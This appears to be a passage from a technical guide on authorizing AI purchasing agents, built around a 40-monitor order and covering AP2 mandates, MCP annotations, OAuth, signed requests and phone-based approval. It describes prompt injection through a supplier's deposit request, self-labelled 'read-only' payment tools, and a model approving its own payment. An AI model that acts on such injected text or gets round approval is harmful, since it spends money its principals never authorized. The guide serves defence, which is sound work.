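The `cnf` field contains the agent's public key, so only software with the matching private key can use the mandate. The `exp` field is set to Friday at 17:00, written as a count of seconds. The manager views and approves the content on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.

When the agent finds model A at $289, the supplier signs a description of the checkout. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this description, so any later change to the price or quantity would break the match. The payment provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential. The supplier then checks the order against the Checkout Mandate and returns a signed receipt. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a constraint the verifier doesn't recognise counts as failed.

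This mandate would block the clearance offer, because the supplier must find exactly 40 matching monitors in the checkout, not 60. It would also block an order for graphics cards. But somebody has to list the acceptable models in advance, and a better monitor that the manager hadn't heard of would fail the check. The constraint also prevents the agent from splitting a mandate between checkouts, such as by buying 25 monitors from one supplier and 15 from the other.

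The $300 limit is harder to express. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only the two constraints in the example, and neither covers unit prices. The *Payment Mandate* can limit the total payment. With the quantity fixed at 40 and freight included, a maximum of $12,000 keeps the average price at or below $300. If the manager meant the $300 to exclude freight and raised the maximum to $12,600 to cover it, a supplier with free delivery could charge $315 per monitor. The company could define its own unit-price constraint, but a supplier whose software didn't support it would have to refuse the order.

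AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent duplicate purchases, but it works only if the agent's software complies. The second supplier can't tell from the mandate whether the first has already accepted an order. A payment provider that handles both payments could more easily notice the duplicate.

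Two mandates can also look alike but give the supplier different evidence that the manager agreed. In one of AP2's trust models, the manager approves the mandate and signs it with her own digital credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the screen and signs the mandate with its own key. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key out of the agent's reach, but the supplier still has only the provider's word that she agreed. A supplier with an order for $11,560 should check whose key signed the mandate.

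The specification calls the mandates and receipts together a "non-repudiable" picture of the transaction. They would be strong evidence that the manager approved `MON-27B`, but she could still have mistaken it for a different model. The agent also writes the content that she approves, and AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what she wants.

### Risk flags from the tool's own server

Risk flags usually come from the server that offers a tool rather than from the agent that calls it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard originally from Anthropic for connecting AI models to tools, a server can attach annotations to a tool it offers. The November 2025 revision defines four annotations that concern the tool's behaviour.

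| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

The hints on destructive and repeated actions matter only if the tool isn't read-only. If a server provides no annotations, the client (the agent-side software that connects to the server) should assume by default that the tool can cause damage, that a retry may repeat the effect and that the tool reaches the outside world.

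The specification tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because servers write their own annotations. If a harness runs read-only tools without asking anyone, a malicious server could label its payment tool `readOnlyHint: true`, and the harness would run it unattended. RFC 3514, Steven Bellovin's April Fools' joke from 2003, proposed that attackers set an "evil bit" in their network packets so that firewalls could discard them. A self-declared risk flag has the same flaw, because it catches only honest senders.

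A harness can still use an untrusted hint, but only to add checks. It can ask the manager before running a tool that the server labels destructive, and keep its usual checks for a tool labeled harmless. A server that labels every tool destructive would bother the manager with needless questions, but wouldn't cause a $12,000 loss.

Even an accurate annotation may fail to show the risk in the monitor order. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a payment service could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false, even though nobody can get the money back. The hints also describe the tool rather than the individual call, so they are the same for an order of one cable and an order of 40 monitors.

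A company can label tools itself instead of relying on the server. It could mark the payment tool as irreversible, whatever the tool's server declares. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes two research systems, AgentArmor and VerifiablySafe, in which developers or administrators assign such labels. Someone would have to update the labels when a tool changes.

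### What a declared purpose can and can't reveal

A stated purpose can reveal a suspicious delivery address as well as a wrong product. If the screens are meant for the third floor but are being sent to a private flat, the mismatch is grounds for the purchasing system to stop the order, even though the price and quantity are fine.

The stated purpose is also useful for investigating mistakes later. In the shopping example, Liu and colleagues want the audit trail to show what the user said, how the system interpreted it, which defaults it applied and when she confirmed. An investigator could use this to work out whether a mistaken purchase began with a vague request, a misreading by the model or a misleading consent page. The stated purpose doesn't have to be true to help, since a false one in the log can itself be a clue.

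A declared purpose becomes a problem when a system treats it as a reason to allow an action. A model that follows the line in the supplier's quotation about a $2,000 deposit into a separate account might declare that it is paying the deposit so that the supplier can ship the monitors. That purpose fits the task, and the model may have no sign that it is wrong. A checker that compares the payment with the declared purpose would find no mismatch, because the attacker's text shaped both.

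The checker would do better to compare the payment with the manager's own instruction, which the supplier can't edit. Wang and colleagues call this intent anchoring. But instructions are often too vague to check against, and the manager's doesn't mention deposits. Some even authorize what an attacker wrote. For example, a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has, on a literal reading, authorized whatever the file contains.

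If the checker is itself a language model, the attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable model won't remove this weakness and can't supply facts that the user never stated. The agent could ask the user for those facts, though. Wang and colleagues cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which agents that could ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74% over agents that couldn't. That result measures task success, not security, but asking about freight or deposits would help with both. For the deposit, the company could more simply use a list of permitted payees, which would block the separate account without any judgement about purpose.

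### Intent checks in experiments

Researchers have built several versions of the check. In Task Shield, a language model judges whether each tool call serves the user's request. MELON runs the task again with the request masked and compares the two runs. Agent-Sentry also compares actions with the original request. Wang and colleagues report that 2.07% of attacks succeeded against Task Shield and that Agent-Sentry detected more than 90% of attacks.

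These figures support the claim that comparing actions with the task exposes many injected ones, but they measure how often attacks succeed, not how often the check detects them. An attack can also fail because the agent ignored it. An attacker who knows about the check can make the injected text look like part of the task, as the deposit line does.

Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for either system, and a company would need one before it let the check block orders. Suppose its agents make 1,000 tool calls a day and two of them come from injected text. A check that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate calls would raise about 20 false alarms a day and roughly two real ones. If ten out of eleven alarms are false, staff may well stop reading them.

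Two related experiments come closer to measuring that drawback. RTBAS, which asks the user to confirm only the actions it flags as risky, prevented all targeted attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. AutoPermissions predicts whether a user would approve an action and is right 85.1% of the time. If it decided for users, about one in seven decisions would differ from their own. As with policy translation, it also matters whether the errors are wrong approvals or wrong refusals.

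### Twenty-one products, none with intent anchoring

A survey that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 gives some evidence on whether companies use such checks. They examined 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April. The production systems were widely used platforms for coding, operating computers and business tasks, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and agreed on categories. One of them then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

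Intent anchoring audits an agent against the user's ordinary task description, query history or earlier behaviour, without requiring any explicit security action from the user. Five of the papers proposed such a mechanism, but none of the 21 products or the plugins had one. Sixteen products let people restrict the agent's tools, files or network access, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 enforced written policies. No product let users label data or tools by how much to trust them.

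The count of zero may be too low, because the survey relied on public documents and a company may not disclose every internal check. The count also leaves out CrewAI, a framework for building agents that can use one model to judge another, because the survey classifies that judge as policy enforcement.

Wang and colleagues overinterpret the count when they treat it as a natural experiment in which 21 developers independently found human decisions more reliable than automated ones. Two of the five papers on intent anchoring date from 2026, so companies had little time to adopt their methods before April. The survey also offers two other, untested explanations: customers may not value a safeguard they never see, and a refusal with no visible cause is hard to explain to the person who just requested the action.

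The written policies in these products are not always more reliable. In 5 of the 14 products with policies, at least some of the rules are plain text that the model is supposed to follow, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. If the office manager's company wanted to try intent anchoring alongside its fixed limits, it could first have the check record its verdicts on real orders without blocking any. After a few weeks, the company would know the check's false-alarm rate on its own orders.

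## Carrying the information inside the request

Once the company has decided whose statements to rely on, it has to get those statements to the purchasing system unaltered. It can include them in the order at three levels: as claims in the access token, as header fields in HTTP (the protocol web services use for requests), or in the header of each network packet.

| Level | Example from the monitor order | Who adds it | Who can read it | Who can verify it |
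|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token | At most 40 monitors and $12,000 | The authorization server | Every system that receives the token | Anyone with the server's public key |
| HTTP header field | Which company's agent sent the order | The harness, or a gateway in the company's network | The receiver and any proxy that decrypts the connection | Anyone with the sender's public key, if the sender signed that field |
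| Packet header | A request for an agent that sells monitors | The agent's software or the first router | Every router on the route that supports the protocol | Still open in current proposals |

### Checking a signed token

The token for the monitor order might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.example.com",
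  "iat": 1794409200,
  "exp": 1794409500,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "max_quantity": 40,
    "max_total": "12000.00",
    "total_includes_freight": true
  }],
  "cnf": {"jkt": "..."}
}
```

The `client_id` claim names the agent and `sub` names the manager. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires receiving services to use both when they decide on access. This Internet-Draft applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Version 03 dates from July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the work and replaced it with its own draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

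Before it reads the limits, the purchasing system makes four checks.

1. **Signature.** It checks the signature with the authorization server's public key. The purchasing system must get this key from the server, not from the token, because an attacker could sign a forged token and enclose a matching key.
2. **Issuer.** The `iss` claim must name a server that the company trusts to authorize purchases. A genuine signature from a supplier's server isn't enough.
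3. **Audience.** The `aud` claim must name the purchasing system. Without this check, a dishonest calendar service could take a token that the agent had sent it and present it to the purchasing system.
4. **Expiry.** The time in `exp` must lie in the future. This token lasts 300 seconds.

Only then does the purchasing system compare the order with the limits. None of the four checks establishes who sent the token.

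### Why a stolen token still works

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which can be used by anyone who has them. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash for this reason. If the harness wrote its full token to an error log, a contractor who read the log within five minutes could order 40 monitors for delivery to his own address, and his order would pass all four checks. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which someone steals a token from a log file or crash dump and starts a new transaction for a larger amount.

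Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that became RFC 9449 in 2023, ties the token to a cryptographic key. When the harness requests a token, it proves it holds a private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token's `cnf` claim. With every order, the harness then sends a short signed proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The purchasing system checks that the proof's public key matches the fingerprint. The contractor has the token but not the private key, so he can't make a valid proof.

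A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the quantity and delivery address. If the contractor intercepted a proof before the purchasing system received it, he could attach it to a different order sent to the same URL.

HTTP Message Signatures, which became RFC 9421 in 2024, can close this gap. The harness lists the parts of the request to protect and signs them together. To protect the body, it adds a `Content-Digest` header with a hash of the body and signs that header too. Changing 40 monitors to 60 would then change the hash. The signature doesn't protect parts that the harness leaves off the list.

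According to Flanagan, the OAuth working group met on 14 September 2026 to discuss a proposal for binding access tokens to keys with these signatures. She notes that discussion in the group doesn't make a proposal a standard. Kasselman and colleagues describe a related profile that requires the sender to sign the request's method, path and query, the hash of its body, and the sender's own identity token.

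Proof of possession protects against someone who steals a token, but not against a confused deputy. If an agent were tricked into paying a false deposit, the harness would still sign the payment with the right key.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

A supplier may have no relationship with the company's authorization server but still want to know whose agent is placing an order. Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their network addresses or by the `User-Agent` header, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth uses HTTP Message Signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. The monitor order might begin like this, with line breaks added for readability:

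```http
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example.com
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1794409200;expires=1794409260;
  keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

1. The company publishes its agents' public keys in a directory at a fixed path on its own domain.
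2. The harness lists the parts of the request to sign. It must include the supplier's host name or the full address, as well as the company's own entry in `Signature-Agent`.
3. It adds a creation time, an expiry time, a key identifier and the tag `web-bot-auth`, then signs everything and sends the order.
4. The supplier fetches the directory named in `Signature-Agent`, or uses a stored copy, and looks for the key there.
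5. The supplier checks the signature and treats the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it lacked the information to decide, for instance because the company's directory was offline.
6. The supplier decides under its own rules what to do with the order.

In step 4, the supplier must look for the key only in the directory named in the request. If it searched every key it had ever stored, an attacker could sign with his own key, put the company's address in `Signature-Agent` and pass as the company. The company couldn't detect this, because the supplier would never contact the company's directory.

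A valid signature proves that someone with a key from the company's directory signed the listed parts. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. An order for 400 monitors would verify just as well as one for 40. To learn what the agent may buy, the supplier also needs evidence such as an access token or an AP2 mandate.

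The harness can also sign a header containing the order's purpose, but the supplier is free to ignore it. An example in an early version of the proposal had a purpose field, which is missing from later versions.

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, introduced two forerunners of the draft on the IETF HTTP group's mailing list in May 2025, with a link to a live demonstration (Meunier 2025). The IETF has since formed a Web Bot Auth working group, announced in a *WG Action* notice, and the group has adopted the proposal. Version 00 of its draft is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027, according to the status page for Meunier and Major's document. The draft is meant to become a standard but isn't one yet.

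Implementations exist in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and some live systems still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header. But Meunier and Major acknowledge that most HTTP requests have no signature, and that a missing signature does not show whether a person or a program sent the request.

### Headers for risk and governance

HTTP headers could also contain risk flags. *HTTP Header Fields for AI Context Safety and Governance* (Vidiniotis, 2026) proposes six families of headers whose names start with `CRP-`. They cover, for example, the risk that a model has made something up, the type of human oversight and the system's class under the EU's AI Act. The `CRP-Agent-` family describes the state of an agent's work and a "safety budget" for a chain of agents.

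These headers are attached to calls to language models rather than to purchase orders, though one agent can also pass them to another. A gateway must remove them before a call reaches the model's provider, so the model never reads them. This keeps them separate from the prompt, where an attacker's instructions could conflict with them. An agent that receives the headers would still have to find out who assessed the risk and how.

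The proposal protects its audit records with an HMAC, a check value that the sender computes with a secret key. The same key is used to create and check an HMAC, so if the company gave a supplier the key to check a record, the supplier could also forge records. Meunier and Major ban HMACs from Web Bot Auth because shared secrets make it impossible to prove who signed. Vidiniotis announced version 00 on 28 May 2026, when two implementations were in development. That version lapses by the end of November unless he renews it.

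### Moving the checks into routers

Some engineers want networks to read information about agents too. Eckert (2026), in *Framework for Agent Communications Internet Protocol (ACIP) based Agent Aware Networks*, proposes a new packet header for this purpose. Version 00 dates from March 2026 and had an expiry date of 13 September 2026. Eckert, who works at Futurewei Technologies, doesn't fix the details, but the header for the first packet of the monitor order might contain this:

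```text
Type:              start of a connection
Session ID:        7f31
Responder skill:   sell-office-monitors
Initiator:         purchasing-agent.example.com
Policy metadata:   keep traffic within the US
Encrypted payload: order for 40 monitors at $289
```

The responder skill serves as the destination address. It names a function instead of a machine, so routers can send the packet to any suitable agent. The initiator field identifies the sender or its skills, and routers can use the policy metadata to choose a route or decide whom to admit. The encrypted payload holds the order itself. After the routers set up a connection, later packets can leave out the optional fields and use only the session ID.

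Addressing by skill is convenient if any suitable agent will do, but the manager approved only two suppliers. A router that matched requests only on `sell-office-monitors` might choose a third supplier. To prevent this, the company would need a separate skill name for each approved supplier or a metadata rule that excluded all others.

Eckert's main reason for putting checks in routers is speed. He recalls high-speed trading systems in which add-on firewalls couldn't keep up with the traffic. The routers were fast enough, but the trading protocols weren't designed for routers to filter. He considers HTTP too complex for routers to parse in hardware. He also argues that traffic can bypass a check on a separate device beside the route more easily than one inside a router.

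But Eckert has doubts about scale. If routers keep a record of every connection, they may run out of capacity. The largest comparable system he mentions handled up to 100,000 connections and recovered slowly from failures. If every packet repeats the full header instead, each packet takes more space and processing. He leaves open whether a new protocol would be better than an extension of HTTP.

Deployment would also be difficult. In his reference scenario, an order passes through the company's network, two service providers and the supplier's network, with routers for the new protocol at each boundary. Agents that don't support the protocol could connect through a router that does, but the companies and providers would still have to agree on skill names and on whom to trust.

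Even a router that supports the protocol couldn't check most of the manager's limits, because the price and quantity are in the encrypted payload and the approved suppliers and earlier orders are in the company's records. Eckert accepts that some intermediaries, especially those belonging to the two companies or required by regulators, must be able to inspect the payload, and proposes sharing the encryption key with them. They could then read the order but not the company's records, and there would be more places where someone could steal confidential information.

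Yu (2026), in *Network Trust Framework for AI Agents*, proposes a design that requires less of the network, because ordinary routers don't have to understand tasks. It uses "trusted transport tags", signed records that contain hashes of both agents' identities, a task type, a risk level, an audit level and a validity period. A gateway checks the agent and its authorization, creates the tag and chooses a route. For the monitor order, the tag might be marked "purchase, medium risk" without mentioning monitors. Yu, who works at the China Internet Network Information Center, doesn't want all agent traffic to pass through one control point, and he expects the first uses to be in sensitive fields such as government and finance.

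Tags can still reveal a good deal. Yu warns that hashed identities remain linkable if agents reuse them too widely, and he lists the danger of creating a new means of surveillance as an open problem. A plain hash is also weak protection when there are few candidates, because a network operator with a list of 500 suppliers could hash each name the same way and see which one matches. An attacker who took over the gateway could issue false tags or suppress audit records. The draft, version 00 from 29 June 2026, doesn't define a tag format, so two vendors couldn't yet exchange tags.

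### Replay

An attacker may be able to reuse a captured signature on a different request. Under Web Bot Auth's minimum rules, the harness may sign only the supplier's host name and its own `Signature-Agent` entry. Anyone who captured the signature from a price enquiry could then attach it to an order at the same supplier until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last at most 24 hours and cover more of the request. Some of their test signatures last a hundred years, which is suitable only for testing.

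Signing the whole request prevents that misuse, but an attacker could still send the same order twice and leave the company with 80 monitors. To stop this, the harness can include a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the supplier can reject any order whose nonce it has seen before. If the supplier runs several copies of its service, they need a shared record that checks and stores each nonce in one step. Otherwise two copies could accept the same order at the same moment, as with the shared budget in Schrock's draft. When that record is unavailable, the supplier can't tell from a valid signature whether the order is new.

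### Fields that proxies change or remove

Many companies send their traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request and forwards it over a new connection. A signature on the request stays valid only if the proxy doesn't change the signed parts. If the proxy rewrites a signed path, the supplier sees an invalid signature on a legitimate order. Even reordering the search terms at the end of a web address breaks a signature that covers the full address. The harness could sign fewer parts of the request, but a malicious proxy could then change the unsigned parts without being detected.

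If a proxy removes one signed field, the supplier's verification fails. If it also removes the signature, the order looks like any other unsigned request, so a supplier that expects signed orders from this company should refuse unsigned ones. Alternatively, the supplier's own proxy can verify the signature and report the result to the ordering system over an internal connection, but that system then has to trust the proxy.

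### Headers that grow too large

A token can become too big for the header that contains it. Apache, a common web server, by default rejects any header field longer than 8,190 bytes. Encoding a token's claims as text makes them a third longer, so 6,200 bytes of claims become about 8,270 characters, and the request fails before its permissions are checked. The limits for the monitor order fit easily, but a long Rego policy together with a record of the manager's consent might not.

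Signing each request separately also adds bytes, because HTTP can compress a header that repeats on the same connection but has to send each new signature in full. A supplier could save bytes and processing time by verifying one signature and then issuing a session credential for later requests. But if that credential is a bearer token, anyone who steals it can use it. Reusing one signature also saves bytes but carries the same risk, and Meunier and Major advise against it.

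### Disclosure to every recipient

A signed token is usually not encrypted, so every recipient can read all its claims. If the harness sent the supplier the token shown above, the supplier would learn that the company was willing to pay $12,000 for 40 monitors. A sales agent that had planned to quote $289 might then quote $299. The purchasing system needs the limit, but the supplier needs only the order and some evidence that the company authorized it.

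Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens with a single intended audience, a short lifetime and as few personal details as possible. When even those details are too much to include, they prefer an opaque token, which has no readable claims and which the receiver looks up at the authorization server. They also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, which would have prevented the contractor from getting the monitors.

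The signing key can reveal information too. If the manager had her own key for Web Bot Auth, suppliers could track her purchases across their sites. Meunier and Major advise using keys that represent a company or role.

### Fields that receivers ignore

HTTP services normally ignore headers they don't recognise. This lets old and new software work together, but it also means a service may ignore a limit sent in a header. Suppose the harness adds the header `Max-Orders: 1` to each request. A supplier whose software doesn't recognise the header would accept a second order as readily as the first. McGuinness's draft avoids this problem for permissions by requiring services that support it to refuse constraints they can't interpret, but HTTP headers have no such rule by default.

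Competing formats make the problem worse. In February 2026, the IETF's HTTP group considered adopting a header that offers several ways to distribute signature keys. One participant objected in *Re: Call for adoption* (2026) that people would implement incompatible variants, and predicted that this would lead to isolated groups of systems or to one variant that everyone copied. Until one format becomes dominant, the company needs each supplier to confirm that it enforces a field, because a supplier that ignores `Max-Orders` returns the same success message as one that obeys it.

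## Carrying the information over a separate control channel

With a separate control channel, the company keeps a limit on a server, and the system that receives the order queries that server before it acts. If the limit travels in a header instead, the company can't be sure the receiver reads it. The monitor order can use a control channel at four points: when the harness requests permission, when a token reaches the purchasing system, when a payment is due, and when the manager has to confirm the payment.

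### Pushing the permission request to the server

In ordinary OAuth, the harness requests permission by sending the manager's browser to the authorization server with the whole request in the web address. The browser's history and server logs may record the address, and anyone who controls the browser can edit it. An agent that operates the browser could raise `max_total` from 12,000 to 21,000 before the consent page loads. A detailed request may also be too long for a web address.

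Pushed Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that became RFC 9126 in 2021, keep the details out of the browser.

1. The harness sends the request, including `authorization_details`, straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
2. The server checks the request, stores it and returns a reference such as `urn:ietf:params:oauth:request_uri:8f2c...`, which might be valid for 60 seconds.
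3. The harness sends the manager's browser to the server with only its client name and this reference.
4. The server shows her the stored request. If she approves, the browser returns to the harness with a one-time code.
5. The harness exchanges the code for an access token.

The server can reject an unknown harness before the manager sees anything, and nobody can change the limits in the browser. But pushing the request doesn't make it correct, because if the harness copied the model's guess about freight, the server stores that guess.

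### Looking up a token

In OAuth, looking up an opaque token is called introspection, and RFC 7662 (2015) defines the exchange. Kasselman and colleagues remark that the word "introspection" means nearly the opposite.

1. The harness sends the order with the opaque token.
2. The purchasing system sends the token to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
3. The server returns the token's current state and, if the token is active, its details.
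4. The purchasing system compares the order with those details and accepts or refuses it.

The reply in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.example.com",
  "exp": 1794409500,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "max_quantity": 40,
    "max_total": "12000.00"
  }]
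}
```

The server can return different details to different callers. It could send the $12,000 figure to the purchasing system and only the token's active status to a supplier. The reply is also current. If the company cancels the task at noon, a lookup at 12:01 returns `"active": false`, whereas a signed token would pass its checks until it expired. If the purchasing system stores replies for ten minutes to save time, it could miss a cancellation for up to that long.

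However, `"active": true` describes only the token. The server never receives the order's quantity or price, so the purchasing system still has to apply the limits itself.

### Asking about one payment

In the third exchange, an enforcement point queries a decision point about a specific action. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for these queries. The specification comes from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group and became final in January 2026. Final specifications are not subject to further revision, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025), so a company can build on this one with less risk than on an Internet-Draft.

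Suppose the first supplier has accepted the order and the agent now wants to pay the $11,560. The harness sends the payment to a gateway that the company runs in front of the payment service. The gateway is the enforcement point, and it sends this question to the company's decision point:

```http
POST /access/v1/evaluation HTTP/1.1
Host: decisions.example.com
X-Request-ID: pay-7c19
Authorization: Bearer ...
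Content-Type: application/json

{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "manager-417",
    "properties": {"agent": "purchasing-agent"}
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "pay",
    "properties": {"amount": "11560.00", "currency": "USD"}
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "supplier_account",
    "id": "V-1041",
    "properties": {"purchase_order": "PO-8812"}
  },
  "context": {
    "time": "2026-11-11T10:20:00-05:00",
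    "reversible": false
  }
}
```

The specification requires a subject, an action and a resource, while `context` is optional. It defines only this overall structure, so the company chooses names such as `amount` and `reversible`. A request can have only one subject, and there is no standard field for an agent acting on the manager's behalf. This company lists the agent among the manager's properties, but another might make the agent the subject and mention the manager elsewhere. A policy written for one layout wouldn't work with the other.

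The company's policy requires the manager's confirmation for any irreversible payment above $5,000, so the decision point replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
X-Request-ID: pay-7c19

{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {"reason": "approval_required"}
}
```

The status code 200 means the decision point processed the question, not that it allowed the payment. A gateway that treats every 200 as permission would pay even when the decision point had denied the payment. Codes such as 401 and 500 indicate a fault in the exchange itself. A 401, for example, means the gateway failed to prove its identity to the decision point.

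A positive decision can also come with conditions in its `context`, such as an instruction to notify the finance department. If the gateway doesn't understand a condition, the specification permits it to reject the decision but doesn't require it to. The company therefore shouldn't express an essential limit as a condition on a "yes" unless it knows that its gateway enforces that condition. Receivers must ignore unknown fields in a question, so if the gateway put a risk flag in a new top-level field called `risk`, the decision point would evaluate the payment without the flag.

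Gazitt and colleagues also state that the decision point has to trust the enforcement point, which is responsible for carrying out the decision anyway. The gateway must therefore take the amount and payee from the payment it will forward, and the value of `reversible` from the company's own records, not from anything the model wrote.

A gateway can send several authorization requests in one message, such as one for the $11,560 and one for a $600 freight charge. The decision point evaluates each request independently, so it needs to keep its own running total to detect that the two amounts together exceed $12,000.

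### Approval on the manager's own device

The payment now needs the manager's confirmation. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), another OpenID specification, lets the authorization server contact her on a device that the agent doesn't use.

1. The harness sends the authorization server a request that identifies the manager and contains the payment's details.
2. The server returns a request identifier and an expiry time.
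3. The server sends a notification to the manager's phone. She unlocks the approval app, reads the details, and approves or denies the payment.
4. The harness asks the server for the result at intervals, or waits for the server to notify it.
5. If she approved, the server issues an access token for this payment.
6. The harness submits the payment again with the new token, and the gateway asks the decision point again. This time the gateway includes evidence of the approval, and the reply is `"decision": true`.

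The separate device matters because the agent may be able to answer any question it can reach. If the harness asked "Approve this payment?" in the chat and accepted any "yes" from the conversation, the model could write the "yes" itself, perhaps following an instruction in the supplier's quotation. An agent that operates the manager's browser could click an "Approve" button there. An emailed link is no safer if the agent can read her email. Even a phone is a poor choice if she mirrors its screen on a computer that the agent controls.

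A well-built harness can show a confirmation window that the model can't reach, which may stop a bad payment. But the payment service can't verify that the window appeared. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself. The harness has to turn that confirmation into a grant from the authorization server, for example through CIBA, before using the protected service.

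They also note that CIBA starts with a request from the client, here the harness, so it doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises mid-task. The gateway detected that this payment needed approval, but under CIBA it can only refuse the payment and rely on the harness to start the procedure.

### What the approval screen must show

A notification that reads "purchasing-agent requests approval" would give the manager nothing to check. For this payment, the screen might read:

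```text
Pay First Supplier (V-1041)            $11,560.00

For:           40 monitors at $289, order PO-8812
Freight:       not included; $440 of the budget remains
Bank account:  ending 4471, on file for this supplier
Requested by:  purchasing-agent, for your monitor order
Covers:        one payment, until 10:40 today

Nobody can reverse this payment.

[ Deny ]                               [ Approve ]
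```

The amount and payee have to match the data that the company's systems will enforce. The line about the bank account would help her catch the fraudulent $2,000 deposit, because the screen would show an account that wasn't on file. The words "one payment" prevent the misunderstanding that let an agent spend $12,000 several times.

CIBA lets the client supply a short `binding_message` so that the user can match the prompt on her phone with the one on the other device. If the harness filled this field with model output, an attacker's text could appear on the phone, such as "Routine deposit, already cleared by finance." The server should build the screen from the structured details and the company's own supplier register, and restrict `binding_message` to something like a four-digit code.

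Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complex, much as they rarely read terms of service, and that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. The company could therefore leave small or reversible payments to its policy and use the phone only for payments like this one.

### Identity, policy and enforcement in the AI-Auth draft

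These exchanges only work if someone has given the harness an identity and written the policy. Version 02 of the AI-Auth draft by Kasselman and colleagues, from June 2026, describes the whole arrangement as an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The model is a set of functions rather than a product, and a company may combine them in one system or divide them among several. For the monitor order, it could divide them like this:

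| Function | Where the company could put it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: identifiers, credentials and their provisioning | A provisioning service | A short-lived credential for the harness |
| Authentication | The harness and each service it contacts | Proof that the harness holds the credential's private key |
| Authorization | The authorization server and the decision point | A token to the harness and a decision to the gateway |
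| Policy | Versioned rules that the finance and security teams maintain | Rules for the other functions |
| Monitoring and remediation | A logging and alert service | Audit records, and signals to reduce or end access |
| Compliance | Auditors | Findings on whether the records match the policy |

The services that receive tokens handle enforcement, which has no separate layer in the model. They combine the token's contents with their own policy, so the gateway handles enforcement for the payment. The provisioning service gives the harness a credential, the harness uses it to obtain a token, and the gateway uses the token to query the decision point.

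Each layer depends on the ones below it, starting with the identifier. Before issuing a credential, the provisioning service may check the agent's software and the environment it runs in. If the service gave the purchasing agent's identity to the wrong program, the authorization server and the gateway could both follow their rules and still let that program pay.

Kasselman and colleagues deliberately leave the policy format open because rules differ so much between companies. They ask only that policy be versioned, open to review and consistent across components. The company could therefore switch to another AuthZEN product for its decision point without changing the basic requests the gateway sends, but it might have to rewrite its rules.

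The draft has stricter requirements for records. Each audit log must include the agent, any user, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related events. It must also record any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. An investigator could then follow `pay-7c19` from the first refusal to the payment, if the company uses that identifier in every log.

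### Agent channels

The "agent channels" that Chan and colleagues propose keep agents' requests apart from other traffic, much as a guest Wi-Fi network keeps visitors' devices apart, whereas a control channel carries information about a request, such as whether the manager approved a payment. A supplier might have a website for people and a separate interface for agents. Orders sent through that interface could still contain tokens, which the supplier could look up over a control channel.

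Chan and colleagues give several reasons for the separation:

- A supplier could measure how much of its business comes from agents.
- If malicious text spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, the supplier could close the agent interface while people went on ordering.
- The supplier could apply special rules to agents, such as a procedure for undoing unintended orders, or require each agent to identify itself.
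- An interface designed for agents offers fewer places to hide malicious instructions than a web page, although an attacker could still put them in ordinary text.

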